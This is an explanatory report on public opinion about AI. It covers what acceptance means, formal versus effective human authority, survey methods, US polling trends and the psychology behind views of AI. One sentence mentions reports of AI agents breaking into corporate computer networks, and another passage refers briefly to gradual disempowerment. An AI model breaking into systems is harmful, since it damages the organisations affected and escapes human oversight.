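# Public opinion and political willingness to accept AI-driven change

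## What would it mean for the public to accept AI-driven change?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to make predictions or decisions, write text, or draw pictures. Many people first knowingly tried it after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions. Since then, companies have built AI into search engines, office software and customer-service lines, and governments have begun to write rules for it. Public opinion affects what happens next because customers and workers decide whether to use the tools, and voters choose the legislators who decide what the tools may do.

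Companies, pollsters and politicians all talk about whether the public will "accept" AI. They often mean different things by the word.

### Four meanings of acceptance

Earlier research on energy technology was similarly unclear about what acceptance means. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, found that some scholars count a technology as accepted when people measurably use it, some when people feel positive about it, and some when institutions have put it in place. One influential definition includes "the positive response to, or tolerance of" a project, although welcoming a wind farm is different from putting up with one.

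Accepting AI can mean using it, tolerating it, approving of it or authorising it, which means giving it permission through law or a vote. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to redraft a letter to her landlord. She tolerates the automated voice at her bank because she can find no other way through, and she approves of her hospital using software to check X-rays alongside the radiologist. But in a ballot measure on whether software alone should decide who gets housing benefit, she votes against authorising it. Her choices are consistent because she can throw away a bad letter, whereas the benefit decision binds her and everyone else.

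Plenty of Americans seem to be in her position. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a summary of a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final call, with no human supervising, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Even if every one of those permissive people were a daily user, more than six in ten daily users would still be refusing on any given decision. (An answer to a pollster isn't a vote, of course. The survey measures willingness to authorise.)

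A lack of protest after a technology is installed is poor evidence that anyone approved of it. According to one of the energy papers that Moesker and colleagues reviewed, people "accept all sorts of unwanted outcomes" once a technology is in place.

### Human direction, on paper and in practice

Human direction is people's real ability to steer, correct and reverse the decisions that shape their society. It doesn't require people to do everything themselves. Any large society relies on delegation, which means giving a task or decision to another party that acts on one's behalf. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of catastrophic risks, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that delegation alone takes nothing essential away, provided people can still shape the objectives, challenge the decisions and revise the whole arrangement. They worry about a case where "formal authority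 could persist while effective influence disappeared."

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and effective influence is the power to change what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this distinction with a boss who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who suggests one. The boss finds out which project suits her best with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out which suits him best with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't know and he does, she approves his proposal, because their interests are similar enough that it is better than a blind guess. He therefore decides in (1 − *E*) × *e* of all cases, even though she keeps the right to overrule him in every one.

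Software can take the subordinate's place in this model. Suppose an official has time to study one file in twenty, so *E* is 0.05, and the software always returns a recommendation, so *e* is 1. The software's recommendation then decides 95% of the files, although the official signs all of them. The law hasn't changed, and signing is sensible given the hours available. The model fits only loosely, since software has no career to advance, but its recommendations follow criteria that somebody else chose and that the official might not share.

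A 2014 reform introduced a scoring system in Polish job centres that was much simpler than today's AI. It used 24 pieces of information to sort each unemployed person into one of three categories, which determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could override the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, published by a group that follows automated decision-making, cites early statistics in which they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

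A low override rate does not by itself show that the clerks agreed with the computer. The reported reasons for it were that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. In some offices, though, the score was only one part of a wider assessment. Jobseekers had even less say than the clerks. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that jobseekers had no right to question or appeal their category, and that anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status.

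Yet Poland got rid of the scoring system. State auditors found it ineffective and open to discrimination, and the Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the government had breached the constitution by deciding for itself which data to collect, a decision that belonged to parliament. The government then moved to abolish the scoring by December 2019. The clerks had formal authority but very little effective influence, while the courts and watchdogs above them had both. Anyone who claims that humans are "in control" of an AI system therefore needs to specify which humans, and what they can change.

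### Two claims that are easy to run together

Many people expect opposition to AI to fall once it brings visible benefits, such as curing diseases, saving people money or doing their paperwork. A much stronger claim is that a public which has stopped objecting to AI will also let it make decisions that people can no longer steer or reverse. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, a country might grow fond of AI medicine and still require by law that a doctor make the final decision.

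The first claim would have good support if people's opposition fell after they personally gained from AI, and fell further than it did among similar people who hadn't. A finding that users like AI more than non-users do is much weaker evidence, because people who already liked the idea were probably the first to try it. Opposition that held steady or grew as use and benefits spread would count against the claim.

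*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) offers limited evidence of that last kind. The study gave the same questionnaire to about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and to about 1,500 in the summer of 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decision-making rose from 23% to 30%. But the second round took place only about nine months after the release, amid a surge of press coverage, when probably few people had seen much benefit. The result counts against the idea that exposure alone wins people over, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of benefits.

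Evidence for the second claim would be that as people come to like AI more, they also become more willing to give up the human signature, the appeal or the right to switch the system off. Votes for laws that remove these protections would be stronger evidence. Evidence against the claim would be a demand for human control that doesn't weaken as people come to like AI more, or that persists even when the survey question tells them to assume AI's benefit. For example, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool were proven more accurate. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* describes a survey in which more than 70% wanted a right to deal with a human in medical, legal, educational and government settings. Both regular AI users and novices supported that right.

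Both findings count against the second claim, but how strongly is debatable, because people can endorse a right on a questionnaire without giving anything up. They might answer differently if having a human reviewer meant waiting three more weeks.

The Swiss researchers also measured control separately from acceptance, which few surveys do. They distinguished four arrangements: a human decides alone, a human decides with AI assistance, AI decides and a human may intervene, or AI decides alone. Support for a human deciding alone rose from 18% to 26%. The third arrangement is ambiguous. It describes the Polish clerk's position exactly, but someone who chooses it in a survey may be picturing a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The question can't reveal whether that person would notice, or mind, if the reviewer had two minutes. Control could therefore shrink even if the second claim is false.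 *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) centres on this possibility, arguing that people could lose influence through many small replacements by AI, without a single takeover.

### How to read the evidence

Most evidence on these questions comes from surveys, and a survey's design limits what it can show. A repeated poll uses the same question with a new sample each time, so it tracks the public as a whole but not individuals. A panel study follows the same people, so it can show whose views changed and what happened to them in the meantime, although some drop out and the rest may get used to the questions.

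In repeated surveys from Rutgers, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, when it stood at 46%. But it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These figures don't show whether individuals changed their minds about AI or whether people with different views of AI now call themselves Democrats and Republicans, which a panel study could determine.

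Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a survey of such a pool, with 1,330 respondents in early 2026 and 1,320 that summer. Comparing the overall results from the two periods doesn't show whether any individual's views changed.

Every sample also misses the true figure by some amount through chance. The margin of error is the range within which the true answer probably lies, which Kennedy and Atske (2026) call "wiggle room" in *How precise are polls really?* Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that with a margin of plus or minus 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level, 95 out of 100 identical surveys would land within 3 points of the true figure. In the same poll, the margin rises to about 6 points for the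 lead of one answer over another, and to about 8 points for a single answer in a subgroup of 160 people.

The change between two polls also has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. If each poll has a margin of 3 points, the change in one answer has a margin of about 4, the square root of 3² + 3². Similarly, two simple random samples of 1,500 could differ by about 3.6 points by chance, so the seven-point Swiss rise looks real. A two-point change between polls of that size is usually due to chance.

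The margin of error also covers only errors due to chance. It assumes that the pollster drew people at random, but many surveys use internet volunteers, who may not resemble the wider population, as PBS warns in its guide to polls. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that only 18% of 112 studies of AI opinion had used random sampling. The Rutgers survey didn't use it either. It set quotas for age, sex, race and region and then adjusted the results to match the population, which helps, but its small differences deserve less trust than its large ones. The gap between 72% and "fewer than one in ten" is large enough to trust.

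Question wording can distort survey results more than sampling does. Before 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people whether they had "ever used" an AI chatbot, and put the question only to those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. It then changed the question, so a jump in that year's figure could come partly from the new wording. People also understand the term "AI" differently. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. If someone approves of AI while picturing a chatbot, that doesn't show whether they would accept its use in parole decisions. Even an accurate summary of results can mislead. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% said the two were equal. A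 report that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would be correct but would leave out the largest group.

Researchers can use the effect of wording in a survey experiment. They split respondents into groups at random, give each group a different text, and compare the answers. One group might read about a cancer drug that AI helped discover, while the other reads about something unrelated. Because the groups are random, a difference in answers beyond the margin of error must come from the text. This is the cleanest test of the first claim, but reading about a benefit is very different from living with it.

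A conjoint experiment suits the second claim better. Respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. For example, one benefits office might take two days, make few mistakes and allow no appeal to a person, while another takes three weeks but allows an appeal. Although the choices are still hypothetical, researchers can use thousands of them to work out how much each feature counted, and so how much speed or accuracy it would take for respondents to give up the appeal to a person.

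Exit polls, which survey people who have voted and often include interviews with early voters, get closer to actual behavior. They can show whether voters worried about AI chose different candidates than other voters did. But they leave out people who didn't vote, and because a vote for a candidate is a vote for many positions at once, they rarely isolate how much the issue of AI affected the vote.

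What people say they want (stated preference) can differ from what their choices show (revealed preference). Surveys mostly collect stated preferences. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions were about what people know or believe about AI, and only 7% were about what they do. They also caution that people may support an AI application without intending to use it.

People's behaviour reveals their preferences only if they had an alternative, so 72% use does not establish that the public accepts AI. Among employed Americans in the Rutgers survey, 31% said their job requires them to use AI. The Polish jobseekers sat through their computer interviews, but they would have lost their unemployment status if they had refused.

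## What do people in the United States think of AI, and how has that changed?

More Americans are worried than excited about the spread of AI, and the worried share has grown since 2021. The most useful record comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked nearly the same question six times. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest round, on 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults responded, and the margin of error was 1.8 points.

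| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Of the 15-point rise in concern, 14 points came between December 2022 and August 2023. The December survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the jump coincides with the months in which most people first heard about chatbots. On balance, most of the newly concerned came from people with mixed feelings, whose share fell by 10 points, while the excited share fell by 5. A change in the question's wording can't explain the jump, because Pew had already adopted the current wording by December 2022. The 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence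 computer programs" and gave examples of what they do.

The concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even though AI tools spread quickly over the same three years. If the benefits of these tools have been winning people over, either those people are too few to change the total, or others have become concerned at about the same rate.

### Who has moved since 2023

Some groups have in fact moved a long way in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who are more concerned than excited in each age group:

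| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Adults under 30 used to be the least worried group. In 2026, for the first time, a majority were more concerned than excited. Only 11% were more excited than concerned, down from 25% in 2021.

Many young adults must have changed their minds about AI between 2023 and 2026, though part of the 13-point rise in concern among under-30s could come from new arrivals to the age group. People aged 18 to 20 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey and have replaced people who have since turned 30, but they make up only about a quarter of the group. To produce the whole rise, they would need a concerned share about 52 points higher than that of the people they replaced, which isn't believable. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026),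 based on surveys with Bentley University, found a similar shift, with the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

The 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 is harder to interpret. It is probably too large to be due to chance, even with the larger margin of error in a subgroup. But Gallup found that negative views rose in every age group between 2025 and 2026, so the fall needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

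Democrats are also now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal from a few years ago. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51% in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later Democrats were at 56% and Republicans at 49%. The gap has therefore swung by about 22 points since 2023, while the national total is the same as it was then. If the two parties are roughly equal in size, concern must have risen by about 11 points among Democrats and fallen by about as much among Republicans. The Rutgers surveys found the same reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public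 interest.

### Why the polls give such different numbers

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In a Fox News poll four weeks later, only 30% of registered voters said that AI hurts their own lives. In a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an October poll by Reuters and the research company Ipsos, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind (Reuters, carried by CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

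| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Who answered | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, by phone (±3.3 points) | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% harm, 34% good, 11% no opinion |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 1,001 registered voters, by phone or through a text message (±3) | Does AI help or hurt your own life, or make no difference? | 30% hurts, 26% helps, 43% no difference |
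| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 adults, online | Does AI do more harm, more good, or equal amounts? | 39% harm, 9% good, 52% equal |
| AP-NORC (Labow), 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, online or by phone (±2.9) | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Reuters/Ipsos (CNA), six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% said it could |

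Quinnipiac and Fox asked about almost the same thing within a month of each other, but the share choosing harm was 25 points lower in Fox's poll, while the share choosing good was only 8 points lower. The most likely reason is that Fox also let people say AI makes no difference to them, and 43% did. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick good or harm unless they declined to give an opinion. The extra option seems to have drawn about three people away from "harm" for every one it drew away from "good", so many people who choose harm when they have no neutral option probably don't feel much harmed.

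The middle answers also mean different things. Pew's middle group has mixed feelings, Fox's sees no effect, and Gallup's thinks the good and the harm cancel out. Quinnipiac avoided a middle answer by asking about excitement and concern separately. It found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those shares total 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both. Separate headlines that 80% and 52% of Americans are concerned about AI can both be right.

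A change in question wording can create an apparent trend where none exists. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reported that half of voters in a November 2025 Fox poll thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life. In April 2026, only 33% said AI helps people's daily lives. The difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because someone can think AI is a good thing on the whole without believing that it helps much.

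Opinion also depends on what kind of AI people have in mind. In December 2025, RMG Research asked registered voters whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America, and they split almost evenly, 41% to 40%, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025). People seem to judge a chatbot they may have used more favorably than AI in general.

By comparison, interviewing only registered voters rather than all adults probably makes little difference. Young people are less likely to register, but their views on AI are now close to everyone else's. If under-30s made up 20% of adults and 15% of registered voters, adjusting Pew's 2026 figures for that difference would move the concerned share by only about 0.2 points. Registered voters differ from other adults in more than age, but the differences would have to be very large to affect the results as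 much as question wording does.

How pollsters find their respondents can matter more. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared only surveys that had recruited people at random. To explain why he left out panels that anyone can join, he cited one poll of this kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

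The five surveys Roser compared, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, all found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the latest, an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser published the comparison on 16 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections. All five surveys took place before the vote, so they can't show whether the end of the campaign changed anyone's mind.

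### Did opinion get worse in 2026?

The polls disagree more seriously about the past year. The share of people Pew found to be concerned rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, while Quinnipiac's figure for harm rose by 11 points in about the same time. Even if the margin of error for that change is close to 5 points, the rise is more than sampling error would explain. Gallup's figure for harm rose from 31% to 39%. RMG Research's voters went from 48% "good" and 28% "bad" in July 2025 to an even split that December.

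Part of the rise in the share of people expecting more harm in Quinnipiac's polls came from people who previously had no opinion. The share without an opinion fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4. The remaining difference from Pew's results may come from the questions. Pew asks how AI makes people feel, and most of those inclined to worry may already have said so in 2023. Quinnipiac and Gallup ask about good and harm, so a person who was already uneasy can come to expect more harm without changing their answer to Pew. None of the surveys tested this explanation.

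The polls agree more over a longer period, and none of the four series here found the public friendlier toward AI at the end than in 2023. Gallup's 39% in 2026 almost matches its 40% in 2023, so the friendlier result in 2025 looks temporary. RMG Research found an even split in both June 2023 and December 2025. Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI in late 2025, up 7 points in two years. Konduparty, writing in *The American Bazaar*, reported that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 were concerned about the growing use of AI, up from 68% in 2023.

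Quinnipiac's next poll suggests that the rise has at least paused. In Quinnipiac University's second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected more harm than good, about the same as in March.

### Which worries have grown

The clearest increase is in pessimism about jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%, so they are now as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac, which sets no time limit, found a rise from 56% to 70%. In all the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys from 2026, 7% or less predicted more jobs.

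People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general, although that fear is growing too. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The contrast is sharpest for Gen Z, which Quinnipiac defines as people born between 1997 and 2008: 81% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. Some may expect the losses to fall on people still looking for work, which would make the two answers consistent. Worry is also higher when the question covers the whole household. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that about half of adults feared AI could cost someone in their household a job, based on an Ipsos (2026) survey of 4,531 people on 3–8 June.

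In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Voters didn't have to choose the biggest threat, so the percentages show how common each worry is but little about how strong it is.

Two other worries grew by about 10 points between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who believe the people and organisations leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables). Only 5% in both polls thought those leading AI development did represent their interests.

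In both years, about three-quarters of adults said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21% said AI had a lot of impact on their daily lives. Expectations of harm therefore rose without a matching rise in the impact people reported, which suggests that people are reacting more to what they think is coming than to what has already happened to them.

Fear of losing control of AI has also held steady, at 62% in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll and about the same in August 2025. This is surprising because, between the two polls, voters heard reports of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) breaking into corporate computer networks. Perhaps the reports mostly reached people who were already afraid. In August 2025, more people worried about political chaos (77%) and permanent job losses (71%) than about losing control,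 according to BusinessWorld.

Quinnipiac's September poll found a higher figure with a softer question. In it, 38% of adults said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is fair if a small risk counts, but someone who is "somewhat concerned" may think the chance is tiny. More respondents worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

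Opinion is less negative on some issues. Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm and 43% more good. In the Fox poll, voters thought by 38% to 32% that AI helps the country compete abroad, but 63% thought it hurts privacy and only 13% thought it helps.

### Where the parties agree and where they divide

Most people in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but polls differ on the size of the partisan gap. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view. AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September. The share of Republicans who hold this view may have fallen over the summer, as President Trump argued against slowing down. But YouGov recruits volunteers and AP-NORC samples at random, so the difference between the two polls isn't enough to show that Republican opinion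 changed.

The national figure is steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who hold this view at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16% did. Without that option, some of them might have chosen "about right", which would help explain why AP-NORC's figure for that answer is 8 points higher.

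Members of both parties also want the government to keep AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on control, workers and innovation, but the environment mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and foreign competition mattered more to Republicans.

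The order of those priorities is more informative than the eight-in-ten figure, because respondents could call every goal very important. AP-NORC also didn't define "human control", so respondents had to decide whether it meant being able to shut an AI system down or just requiring an official's approval.

Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether AI does harm than on how concerned they are and whether the government is doing enough. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The gap was wider among those "very concerned" about AI (49% and 28%), and wider still among those who said the government isn't doing enough to regulate it (88% and 59%).

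Some of that last gap probably reflects people's views of whoever runs the government rather than their views of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Even so, majorities in both parties favoured stricter regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll (80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans), and a third of Republicans said the Trump administration hadn't taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all.

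Neither party has gained much trust on AI. When Fox made voters choose which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party, 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own side would handle AI better.

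## Why do some people and some countries favour AI more than others?

Few people who answer polls about AI have studied how it works or what it might do to the economy. They base their opinions on general feelings, what politicians and journalists tell them, and guesses about who will gain or lose. Where an opinion comes from affects how easily it changes. One good experience with AI might dispel a vague unease, but it probably won't change the mind of someone who opposes AI because they distrust the government.

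### One feeling behind two judgements

People who like a technology tend to think it is both useful and safe, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite, even though a useful technology can also be risky. A medical scan, for example, can save a patient's life and also expose her to radiation. Psychologists explain this tendency with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risks and benefits from their overall feeling about something. If this explanation is right, telling people about a technology's benefits should also make it seem less risky, even if they are told nothing about its risks.

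In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this with just over 200 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. The researchers randomly chose whether each student's texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks.

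After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text was only about safety. Texts about high benefits lowered the perceived risk of all three technologies studied. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction.

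However, many individual students didn't respond this way. The texts changed the targeted rating in the intended direction in only about half of cases. In 45% of those cases, the other rating also changed as predicted, so the full effect appeared about 23% of the time.

The researchers also asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, such as pesticides and air travel. Some students had about five seconds per item, and others could take as long as they liked. Items rated as more beneficial tended to be rated as less risky, and this pattern was stronger among the hurried students. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 for them and −0.12 for the others, where 0 means no pattern and −1 means that higher benefit ratings always go with lower risk ratings. People usually answer opinion polls quickly too, so their answers about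 AI's risks and benefits may partly reflect a single feeling about it.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with texts in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, using 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The original result held up, except that reading that a technology had few benefits didn't make it seem riskier. They caution that the experiment can't prove that feelings cause the effect. Someone asked about benefits might instead work out whether the technology is worth having overall, and report that. Reading that the technology is safe would then raise the benefit rating through ordinary reasoning.

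Whichever explanation is right, news of an AI-designed drug could make people less worried about AI in general, even though the drug doesn't affect whether AI takes their jobs. That would support the claim that visible benefits reduce opposition, but it would also mean that people's fears could fade while the dangers stayed the same. The reverse can also happen, and a frightening accident might make people think less of a tool that works well. These experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a short text about older technologies, so they can't show how long such an effect would last for AI.

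### Do benefits or risks count for more?

If people weigh AI's benefits more heavily than its risks, making AI more useful might win more support than making it safer. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) examined how people weigh the two in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each of 1,100 Germans rated 15 of these statements, chosen at random, on how likely they were to come true, how risky and how useful that would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

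On a scale from −100% to +100%, the average statement scored +35% for risk, −5% for benefit and −20% overall. Those averages depend on which statements the researchers chose to include. The comparison between statements is more informative:

| Statement about AI | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Improves our health | +24% |
| Serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | +18% |
| Supports me as a helper in my tasks | +18% |
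| Supervises our private life | −51% |
| Decides about our death | −51% |
| Is misused by criminals | −66% |

Perceived benefit predicted these overall ratings about 40% more strongly than perceived risk did. Between two statements with equal risk ratings, a benefit rating one standard deviation higher (a unit based on how much the ratings typically vary) went with an overall rating 0.71 standard deviations higher. Between two statements with equal benefit ratings, a risk rating one standard deviation higher went with an overall rating 0.50 standard deviations lower. Whether people expected a statement to come true made no significant difference.

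Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in the statements' average overall ratings. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 230 people rated each statement and averaging their answers hides most of the disagreement between them. Participants may also have seen little difference between the question about usefulness and the question about whether a statement was positive. If one feeling drives all the answers, as the affect heuristic suggests, a strong link between benefit and overall rating doesn't show that changing people's view of the benefits would change their overall view.

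The German results are consistent with the idea that people will accept some risk from an application they find useful, but they offer less support for the idea that people will hand over control. Participants rated "Decides about our death" lowest for benefit of all 71 statements, so they saw almost no benefit to weigh against the risk.

Differences between the participants were harder to explain. Older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI, but age and gender together accounted for only about 4% of the variation in either. People who felt comfortable with technology and knew more about AI saw more benefit. Knowledge may make people more positive, or people who like AI may learn more about it.

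### Cues from politicians and the press

Most people lack the time to work out a position on every public issue, so they adopt the views of people who seem to know more. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of opinion around this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people who follow politics hear more messages from politicians, experts and journalists. People accept a message unless it clashes with their values and they know enough to notice. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

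It follows that the people who follow politics most closely should agree with leaders when leaders agree, and split along party lines when leaders do. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. By 1970 many liberal leaders had turned against it and well-informed liberals had followed, while well-informed conservatives mostly still supported it.

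Democrats recently overtook Republicans as the American party more worried about AI. This fits Zaller's theory, because it happened as a Republican president championed the technology. It doesn't prove the theory, since Democrats may have reacted to events or to AI companies rather than to their leaders.

There is less evidence outside the United States that opinion on AI follows political lines. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Left-right ideology predicted neither how strongly people supported regulating AI nor what kind of rules they preferred. The researchers pooled the seven countries for this test, so they could have missed a divide in one of them. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) also found that ideology affected views of AI and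 inequality in only 8 of the 28 countries where it measured ideology. Zaller's theory implies that if politicians in other countries take clear sides on AI, their followers will divide as well.

The press can shift opinion too, at least briefly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. Describing AI in human terms, for instance by writing that it "thinks", hardly changed readers' views. But views changed substantially in a group given articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI.

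So the content of the articles mattered much more than the choice of words. However, only 97 of the 815 people in the analysis read the warnings. The researchers also paid everyone to read and tested whether they had, whereas in ordinary life someone who isn't already worried about AI might skip such an article. No group read only about AI's benefits, so the experiment can't show whether good news persuades people as much as warnings do.

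Some researchers think the media help explain opinion in China. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study by Cui and Wu in which Chinese people who used more media saw more benefits in AI, but no more or less risk. Favourable coverage by state-controlled outlets could produce this pattern. People who felt that AI mattered to their own lives were more critical and less influenced by the media, which suggests that positive coverage has the most effect on people who feel AI matters less to them.

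### Trust in institutions

People who trust institutions to supervise AI could feel comfortable with it without knowing much about the technology. Airline passengers similarly assume that the airline and the regulator have inspected the engines.

However, people's trust in a government to regulate AI often reflects their general opinion of that government. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that 57% of Peruvians with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. The same pattern appeared in all 12 countries surveyed, and also held for the United States and the European Union (EU). Few respondents had probably compared the three sets of rules, so they seem to have carried over what they already thought, much as the students did with nuclear power.

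Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their country to regulate it effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

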